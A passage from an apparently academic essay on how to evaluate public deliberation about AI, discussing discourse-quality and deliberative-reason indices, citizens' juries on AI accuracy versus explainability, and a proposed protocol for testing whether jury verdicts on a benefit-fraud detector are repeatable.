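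| Support for spending on social services | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | +0.02 | +0.14 |
| Knowledge about the gas discovery | +0.13 | +0.33 |

People learned from the video, but it had no detectable effect on their policy views. The deliberative event changed several of those views, and the changes were still visible weeks later. Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation rather than information caused the changes.

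That conclusion goes a little too far. The paper's introduction describes the gains in knowledge from the two treatments as statistically indistinguishable, but in the main results, people invited to the event gained more than twice as much. They had two days to question experts, so they received more information as well as more discussion. The experiment shows that the event had effects that a short video could not produce. To isolate the effect of discussion, the experiment would need another group that travelled to Dar es Salaam, heard the same experts and thought about the same questions without meeting in small groups.

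Sandefur and colleagues describe many of the changes as prudent or economically orthodox, which amounts to judging improvement by agreement with experts. But experts disagree, so whether participants' judgement improved depends on which experts are right. Participants turned against cash payments, which brought them closer to Tanzania's policy elite and further from the economists who recommend such payments as a check on wasteful government. They also still favoured spending the revenue quickly, which many economists regard as the central mistake of countries that discover oil or gas.

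### Scoring what people say

A different approach is to assess the discussion itself. Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger and colleagues published the discourse quality index in 2004, drawing on Habermas's account of how people should argue. Coders mark each demand in a transcript, meaning each proposal about what someone should or should not do. They then score how well the speaker justifies it and how respectfully the speaker treats other people and their arguments.

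In a discussion of the fraud detector, "scrap it" would score nothing for justification. "Scrap it, because wrong flags stop honest families' payments" would score higher because it links the demand to a reason, and a second complete reason would raise the score further. To score respect, coders would look at how an official answers. An official would score well for replying that the point is serious but that a human review could prevent the harm, but not for replying that claimants always complain. The index also records whether speakers appeal to the common good or only to their own group's interests.

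These scores let researchers compare one debate with another, but do not show when a debate is good enough. In *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites*, Bächtiger and Lindell point out that research has not established a threshold for high or low quality, and they use a best-practice case as a benchmark instead.

The index does not measure whether a reason is true. An official who gives two well-constructed reasons based on an outdated error rate would outscore a claimant who only describes six weeks without money. Young makes a similar complaint, that norms of discussion reward an educated style of speech. The index also covers only what people say aloud, so it misses a participant who listens in silence and changes their mind for a good reason.

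### Scoring how reasons fit preferences

The deliberative reason index uses participants' survey answers rather than the transcript of their discussion. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people who reason well together should come to share an understanding of how the considerations bear on the options. Any two participants should then agree about what to do roughly as much as they agree about what matters.

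Participants rate a list of considerations and rank a list of policy options, before and after the discussion. For every pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the considerations correlate (*q*) and how closely their rankings of the options correlate (*r*). Each correlation runs from 1, for the same order, to −1, for the opposite order. The gap between *q* and *r* measures the pair's inconsistency. In simplified form,

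index = 1 − 2 × (the average of |*q* − *r*| over all pairs).

A score of 1 means that agreement on the options matches agreement on the considerations exactly for every pair.

Suppose Ana and Ben are discussing the fraud detector. To keep the arithmetic short, they rank the considerations instead of rating them.

| | Ana | Ben, before | Ben, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Considerations* | | | |
| Wrong flags harm honest families | 1 | 1 | 1 |
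| Fraud takes money from people in need | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Claimants cannot see why the software flagged them | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The agency has too few investigators | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| *Options* | | | |
| Review each flag before stopping payments | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rewrite the claim form first | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Use the detector as planned | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Scrap the detector | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Ana's rankings stay the same throughout. She and Ben have very similar concerns, with a correlation of 0.8, but before the discussion their rankings of the options have a correlation of 0. The gap between the two correlations is 0.8, so the index is 1 − (2 × 0.8) = −0.6. Ben puts honest families first but prefers the original plan, perhaps because he has not realised that it stops payments before anyone checks the flag. Once he learns this, he changes his ranking of the options, and their correlation with Ana's rises to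 0.6. The gap falls to 0.2, and the index rises to 0.6.

Two people can score well on the index without agreeing. If the correlation between Ana and Ben were −0.8 on both lists, they would disagree about nearly everything but still score 1, because the gap would be zero. This is an advantage over measures that treat consensus as success, because a group can improve its score by finding out what its members disagree about.

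Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums and found that it rose in the vast majority of them. The size of the rise depended on the forum's conditions, most importantly group building, in which participants work out how they want to deliberate before they turn to the issue. This suggests that organisers should not cut the opening session to save time. However, the forums that did more group building also tended to differ from the others in how they planned to vote. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* identifies this overlap as a limit of the original analysis and examines 22 cases with a different method to separate the conditions' effects.

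As a measure of moral improvement, the index has the same weakness as narrow reflective equilibrium. Two people who both regard a foreign surname as a sign of fraud and both want the harshest option would score 1. So would a group whose members had all copied a persuasive speaker's reasons and conclusion. Researchers also choose which considerations to list, so a group's score does not fall if it overlooks a harm they left out.

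Using the two indices together would rule out some of these failures. If a group's discussion scored well for justification and respect, and its members' preferences also came to fit their reasons, one domineering speaker would be less likely to explain the change. But a respectful, coherent group with a shared prejudice would still score well on both indices.

### Learning or persuasion

Support for public uses of AI rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale in the Norwegian poll, and similar effects have been found elsewhere. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, take it as established that deliberative polls can increase optimism about AI, and ask whether the effect varies with age, gender, education and income. Companies and governments that want to use AI have reason to welcome this effect, so its cause is worth examining.

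Learning and persuasion overlap, because someone persuaded by a good argument has learned something. It is more useful to ask whether the change in judgement depends on the merits of the system. If participants learn, a better system should gain more support than a worse one. If the event simply makes people warm to AI, perhaps because the experts are likeable and the moderators treat everyone well, support should rise however good or bad the system is.

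Comparing participants with people who stayed at home cannot distinguish these explanations, since both predict a rise. A better design would vary the system. For example, the benefit agency's researchers could randomly assign each discussion group to consider one of two fraud detectors. One catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 10% of honest people, while the other catches 60% and wrongly flags 20%. All groups would have the same moderators, format and experts, and would receive accurate figures for their own detector.

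Suppose average support starts at 4 out of 7 in both conditions. If it rises to 5 for the better detector and falls to 3 for the worse one, participants have used what they learned. If it rises to 5 for both, the event has promoted AI without helping anyone to judge it. A control group that reads the figures but does not attend the event would show whether the event helped people distinguish between the detectors more than the figures alone did.

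The researchers could also vary who writes the briefing. Supporters of the detector would write one version and critics another, both using only true statements. Before discussion, participants would probably lean towards the version they had read. If discussion and questioning brought the two sets of groups closer together, that would be evidence that deliberation corrects for a slanted presentation. If the gap remained or grew, that would mean the result depended largely on who wrote the briefing.

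The comparison of two detectors gets around the lack of a correct answer by using a pair in which one detector is better on both counts, so hardly anyone could defend preferring the other. In real disputes, one option is seldom better on both counts. When one detector gives honest people in both groups the same risk of being wrongly flagged and the other makes flags equally reliable for both groups, the experiment could show that participants understood the choice and responded to its details, but not that they chose well.

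## Would another group reach the same judgement?

The benefit agency can probably afford only one citizens' jury on its fraud detector. If that jury votes to suspend the detector, the agency will want to know whether a second jury, drawn from the same population and hearing the same evidence, would have done the same. If so, the judgement is repeatable. A judgement that depends on which 13 people served is a poor guide to what an informed public would think. A repeatable judgement may still be wrong, because two juries can make the same mistake.

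### How often chance divides two juries

Suppose 60% of the population would favour suspending the detector after deliberating, and the agency draws 13 jurors by lottery. The probability that exactly *k* of them favour it is

C(13, *k*) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹³⁻ᵏ,

where C(13, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 13. For seven jurors this is 1,716 × 0.6⁷ × 0.4⁶, or about 0.197. Adding the probabilities for every majority, from 7 to 13 jurors, gives about 0.77. The jury therefore has a majority for suspension 77% of the time and a majority against it 23% of the time. Two separate juries reach opposite verdicts with a probability of 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35%. With 101 members each, they would do so only about 4% of the time.

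Whether two juries agree depends as much on how evenly opinion divides as on the size of the juries. If 80% of the population would favour suspension, two juries of only 13 people would disagree about 1% of the time.

These figures are correct only if jurors judge independently, but jurors influence each other during discussion. When 60% of people favour a proposal, two independent jurors vote alike 52% of the time. Suppose discussion raises this to only about 57%, a correlation of 0.1 between their votes. The table shows how often two panels would then disagree.

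| Size and format of each panel | Members judge independently | Discussion makes votes slightly more alike |
|---|---|---|
| 13 people in one discussion | 35% | 43% |
| 101 people in one discussion | 4% | 39% |
| 101 people in separate groups of about 10 | 4% | 13% |

A large panel loses most of its advantage if everyone can influence everyone else. This is a good reason for deliberative polls to use many small groups.

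Discussion can also make separate juries more alike. If every jury hears the same persuasive witness, they may all reach the same verdict, even if the witness is wrong. Agreement between juries is therefore better evidence when the organisers have varied the witnesses, the briefing and the facilitators.

### Two juries on accuracy and explanation

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports one of the few direct tests on AI. It compares two citizens' juries, held in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019, that each had 18 jurors and followed the same five-day programme. The organisers chose the jurors from 451 people who had answered advertisements, mostly on a job website, and matched them to England's population by age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and comfort with automated decisions. Each juror received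 £500.

The juries considered whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if this makes it less accurate. In each of four scenarios, jurors chose between three imaginary systems. The *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) by the ICO, the data protection regulator that co-commissioned the juries, gives the systems' accuracy. The table shows how all 36 jurors voted.

| Scenario | System A (explains fully, right 75% of the time) | System B (explains partly, right 85% of the time) | System C (explains nothing, right 95% of the time) |
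|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The two juries agreed on the medical scenarios. Five people across both juries chose system B for strokes, so at least 13 of the 18 members of each jury chose system C. Jurors reasoned that an accurate diagnosis matters more to a patient than knowing how the system made it. In the other scenarios, many wanted explanations that would help people improve their prospects or challenge a biased decision. The votes on offenders were also similar in both cities, but each jury was divided, and no system had a majority overall.

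The Manchester and Coventry juries differed on job applicants. Manchester's jurors split equally, with six votes for each system, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose system B. The regulator would have concluded that informed citizens clearly preferred a partial explanation if it had consulted only Coventry, and would have found no preference if it had consulted only Manchester.

This difference could be due to chance. If all 36 people had voted independently and the cities did not differ, a gap at least this large in votes for system B would have occurred about 2% of the time. Across the four scenarios, the chance of at least one such gap was up to 7%, and discussion within each jury would have made one more likely. Because each city had only one jury, it is impossible to tell whether the gap came from a difference between Manchester and Coventry or between the two juries' discussions.

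### Other repeated panels on AI

The RSA, a British charity, also held citizens' juries on AI in healthcare, recruitment and criminal justice. Its participants worried that hiring decisions would go unexplained, and wanted human oversight of decisions about stopping and searching people. They also feared that AI in healthcare would lack empathy. Van der Veer and colleagues' jurors voted almost unanimously for system C, but they expected a doctor to tell patients the result and answer their questions, so the two findings may not conflict. The two projects asked different questions, which makes their verdicts hard to compare, but some of the concerns overlap.

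A survey can show whether people make similar choices without a jury. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, participants read definitions of accuracy and explainability, then used a slider to choose between them for several applications. They valued explanations but gave priority to accuracy. This makes it less likely that the juries' medical verdicts were peculiar to 36 people in two cities, although the survey also told participants that more accurate systems are often harder to explain.

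Meta's community forums provide a larger set of repeated deliberations. Between 2023 and 2025, ten national samples from nine countries were asked whether AI had a positive impact on their lives. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that the share who thought so rose after every deliberation, with increases ranging from 1.1 percentage points in South Africa to 11.8 in Turkey. The direction of change was therefore highly repeatable, but the share itself varied widely, from 47.2% in the United States in 2025 to 88.7% in Nigeria in 2024.

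Deliberation also did little to narrow the differences in opinion between countries. In 2023, the share of participants who saw AI's impact as positive was 27.8 points higher in Brazil than in the United States before the forum, and 27.3 points higher afterwards. Chang and colleagues treat that forum as four separate deliberations, but the countries shared an organiser, a format and an agenda. The consistent rise could therefore come from something they had in common, such as the briefing, as easily as from the merits of AI.

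Researchers can also repeat a process without repeating the question. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Ovadya, 2023) describes three runs of a process in which Americans helped to write rules for AI assistants. Support for the rules was between 75% and 81%, but each run covered a different topic (medical advice, vaccines, or wars and conflicts). The results show that the process can reliably produce popular rules, but not that two groups would write the same ones. A run with more than 1,500 participants takes two weeks and costs about $10,000, so it would be fairly cheap to test this by repeating a topic with another group.

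### The same person on another day

Two groups may differ partly because their members do not always give the same answer when asked the same question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a donated kidney. They repeated some of the pairs over ten sessions in two weeks, changing the order in which the patients and their characteristics appeared.

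One difficult pair in the main study consisted of:

- an underweight patient who would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependant, had waited five years and would be able to work 20 hours a week
- an obese patient who would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants, had waited three years and would be able to work 40 hours a week.

Across all sessions, 53% of choices favoured the underweight patient. Individuals picked the patient they usually favoured about 86% of the time. On easy pairs, they were consistent at least 99% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 people in the analysis were consistent on every repeated pair.

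Carelessness does not seem to explain the changes. In the difficult cases, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual choice than over those that matched it. They were also less consistent when their other answers suggested that they gave the two patients similar priority. This suggests that many of them had no settled preference between the patients.

Unstable opinions could easily change a close jury verdict. Suppose seven of 13 jurors usually favour suspending the fraud detector and six usually oppose it, but each votes against their usual view 14% of the time. The same 13 people would then reject suspension more than a third of the time.

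Jurors who deliberate for five days may be more consistent than people answering 60 online questions per session, often in under ten seconds each, but the only way to find out is to ask them again later. The experiment on Tanzania's natural gas did this, and the average effects of deliberation were still visible some weeks after the event. It is harder to say how long considered judgements about AI last, because Meta's 2023 forum compared answers from before the event with a single survey afterwards.

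*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes questioning people repeatedly before building their preferences into an algorithm, which would help identify fleeting opinions. But if someone can't decide between two patients, asking more often will only measure how undecided they are.

### Wording, witnesses and facilitators

The ICO report acknowledges that the wording of the juries' questions may have led jurors to look at each system from the viewpoint of the majority who receive a correct decision. In the stroke scenario, system C would misdiagnose 50 in every 1,000 patients and give them no explanation. Some industry experts who discussed the results asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being one of those patients. They might have, since system A would misdiagnose 250 in every 1,000. The agreement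 between the two juries does not settle the matter, because both answered the same questions.

Stanford's forum on wearable AI tested one change of wording by asking its 319 American participants who should control what AI glasses record, first in the present and then in a future where many people wear them. After deliberation, 85.5% supported leaving control to the user in the present and 82.6% in the future. Support for glasses that choose what to record but ask permission was 46.0% for the present and 40.5% for the future. These differences are small, but the same people answered both versions and may have wanted to be consistent. Giving each version to a different group would be a stricter test.

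A summary of the same forum's views can depend heavily on which question someone quotes. After deliberation, 67.9% agreed that people should decide for themselves how to use AI glasses in public, based on social norms, yet 64.5% opposed having no rules on public use. A manufacturer could cite the first figure and a regulator the second, and both would be quoting the same group's considered judgement.

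Witnesses may have influenced the British juries too. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the recruitment and criminal justice scenarios, they heard from staff and experts who would use the systems, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in witnesses makes the scenarios harder to compare. Some of the contrast between medicine and the other fields may therefore be due to the choice of witnesses.

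The effect of individual facilitators is even less clear, because the same two people led both juries. Facilitators can affect what a group appears to think, as Google's did when they drew out junior engineers after a senior manager had dominated the morning. A Finnish trial found similar average shifts in opinion with human and automated moderation, but it did not compare individual facilitators. Using the same automated moderator for every group would remove one source of variation, but any bias in its design would affect them all.

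### Who speaks, and for how long

Two groups with equally good facilitators and identical briefings can still differ in whose arguments they hear. *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* (Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, 2012) randomly assigned 470 Americans to 94 groups of five. Each group had to discuss and choose the fairest way to redistribute money its members would later earn from a task, either unanimously or by majority vote. The groups had between zero and five women and no moderator.

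If everyone spoke equally, each person would speak for 20% of the time. The table shows the average share per man and per woman in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority vote: each man | Majority vote: each woman | Unanimity: each man | Unanimity: each woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% | 13.0% | 20.5% | 17.9% |
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.6% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 25.5% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
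| 4 | 18.3% | 20.4% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

Under majority voting, the only woman in a group spoke far less than the men. Requiring unanimity reduced this gap, probably because the group needed her agreement. But unanimity also encouraged the only man in a group to speak, so under that rule the gap was widest in groups of four women and one man. Adding women therefore helped to equalise speaking time only when the group decided by majority and included at least four women.

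Members were more likely to name someone who talked a lot as the most influential person in the group. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant also report in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that in groups with few women and majority rule, interruptions tended to undermine the women, who lost influence in their own eyes and in other people's. Their wider work links women's authority in these groups to more generous decisions about the poor, so unequal discussion may also affect what the group decides.

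These results may not carry over fully to citizens' juries, where facilitators share out speaking time. The participants were also all white and non-Hispanic, and SSRC's *Democracy and Influence in Small Groups* notes that other social inequalities still need study. Even so, balancing a whole jury by gender does not guarantee balance in the small groups its members talk in. If nine men and nine women are divided at random into groups of six, about 31% of the groups will contain two women or fewer.

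### When groups may reasonably differ

Some supporters of citizens' juries would say that juries shouldn't be judged by whether another group would agree. RSA's *What is a citizens' jury?* says that jurors represent their community by looking beyond their own interests, and doesn't claim that they are statistically representative. On this view, a diverse group can offer useful insights whether or not another group would repeat them. The RSA compares them to the jurors in a criminal trial, but that comparison also gives a reason to care about agreement, because a convicted defendant would have good reason to object if a second jury would probably have acquitted on the same evidence.

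A stronger argument is that different circumstances can justify different judgements. In the forum on AI glasses, 80.4% of participants wanted workplaces and schools to decide how people use the glasses there, while 83.5% wanted individuals to decide in private settings. These preferences are consistent because an office differs from a home. Two groups in different places may likewise disagree because each knows something about its local conditions. Pop Stefanija and Heyman value citizens' juries partly for this kind of situated knowledge.

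Researchers should compare reasons as well as verdicts. On shortlisting job applicants, one Coventry juror thought system B could help identify biases, which people could then correct. A Manchester juror feared systems B and C would both reproduce historical bias. Both jurors were concerned about fairness, but they disagreed about what the technology would do, which is partly a factual question. Better evidence about system B might have brought them closer together without changing their values.

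In other cases, groups with the same values reach different verdicts because the facts differ. Suppose two towns hold juries on the benefit agency's detector, and investigators review a flag within two days in the first town but take six weeks in the second. The first jury lets the agency stop payments while it investigates and the second does not, but both believe that no honest family should go without money for more than a week. Both verdicts support the same rule, that the agency may stop payments only if it completes the review within a week. A researcher could check this explanation by asking each jury to judge the other town's case. If the juries swap verdicts, the review time accounts for the difference. If each jury repeats its original verdict, they probably disagree about values or about some other fact.

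Without such a check, people can use "local context" to explain away any inconsistent result. The deliberative reason index can't replace the check, because groups with opposite values can score equally well on it. If the two towns' values do differ, their councils might reasonably adopt different policies. A national agency with one fraud detector would still have to choose one policy, and should not present either jury's verdict as the view of the whole public.

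### A protocol for testing repeatability

A researcher could test how far verdicts on the fraud detector depend on chance, framing and facilitation with about as many people as a medium-sized deliberative poll:

1. Draw 312 people by lottery and assign them at random to 24 juries of 13, balancing gender within each jury. Before any briefing, everyone privately records a verdict and a reason.
2. Give every jury the same facts, but vary the wording. Half read that the detector leaves 90% of honest people alone, and half read that it wrongly flags one honest person in ten.
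3. Have four facilitators lead six juries each, three with each briefing. This exchange prevents a persuasive facilitator from looking like a persuasive briefing. All the juries use the same decision rule, and the researcher records who speaks and for how long.
4. Take a private vote after the discussion. Then show each jury the best argument from a jury that reached the opposite verdict, ask it to judge the case with a shorter or longer review time, and vote again.
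5. Six weeks later, put the original question to everyone again. Ask it twice, six weeks apart, of a comparison group that has not deliberated, to measure how often people change their answers anyway.
6. Publish every jury's votes and reasons, including a statement that the dissenters write themselves.

The researcher should decide beforehand how much variation between juries would count against a verdict. If 60% of people would favour suspension and jurors voted independently, only about 18 or 19 of the 24 juries would be likely to have a majority for it. A few contrary verdicts could therefore arise by chance and would not show that deliberation had failed. If most of those verdicts came from juries with the same briefing or the same facilitator, chance would be a less convincing explanation.

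Even this design would detect only fairly large effects. With the modest correlation assumed earlier, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points for the difference in support between the two briefings, and about 23 for the difference between any two facilitators. A second experiment could use the same briefing throughout and vary the witnesses, for instance by replacing an investigator with someone whose payments the agency had wrongly stopped.

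The dissenting statements would be useful even if every jury reached the same verdict. If 20 juries voted to keep the detector, but the minority in most of them independently objected to its treatment of seasonal workers, the agency would learn of a repeatable objection that it could not find by counting verdicts.
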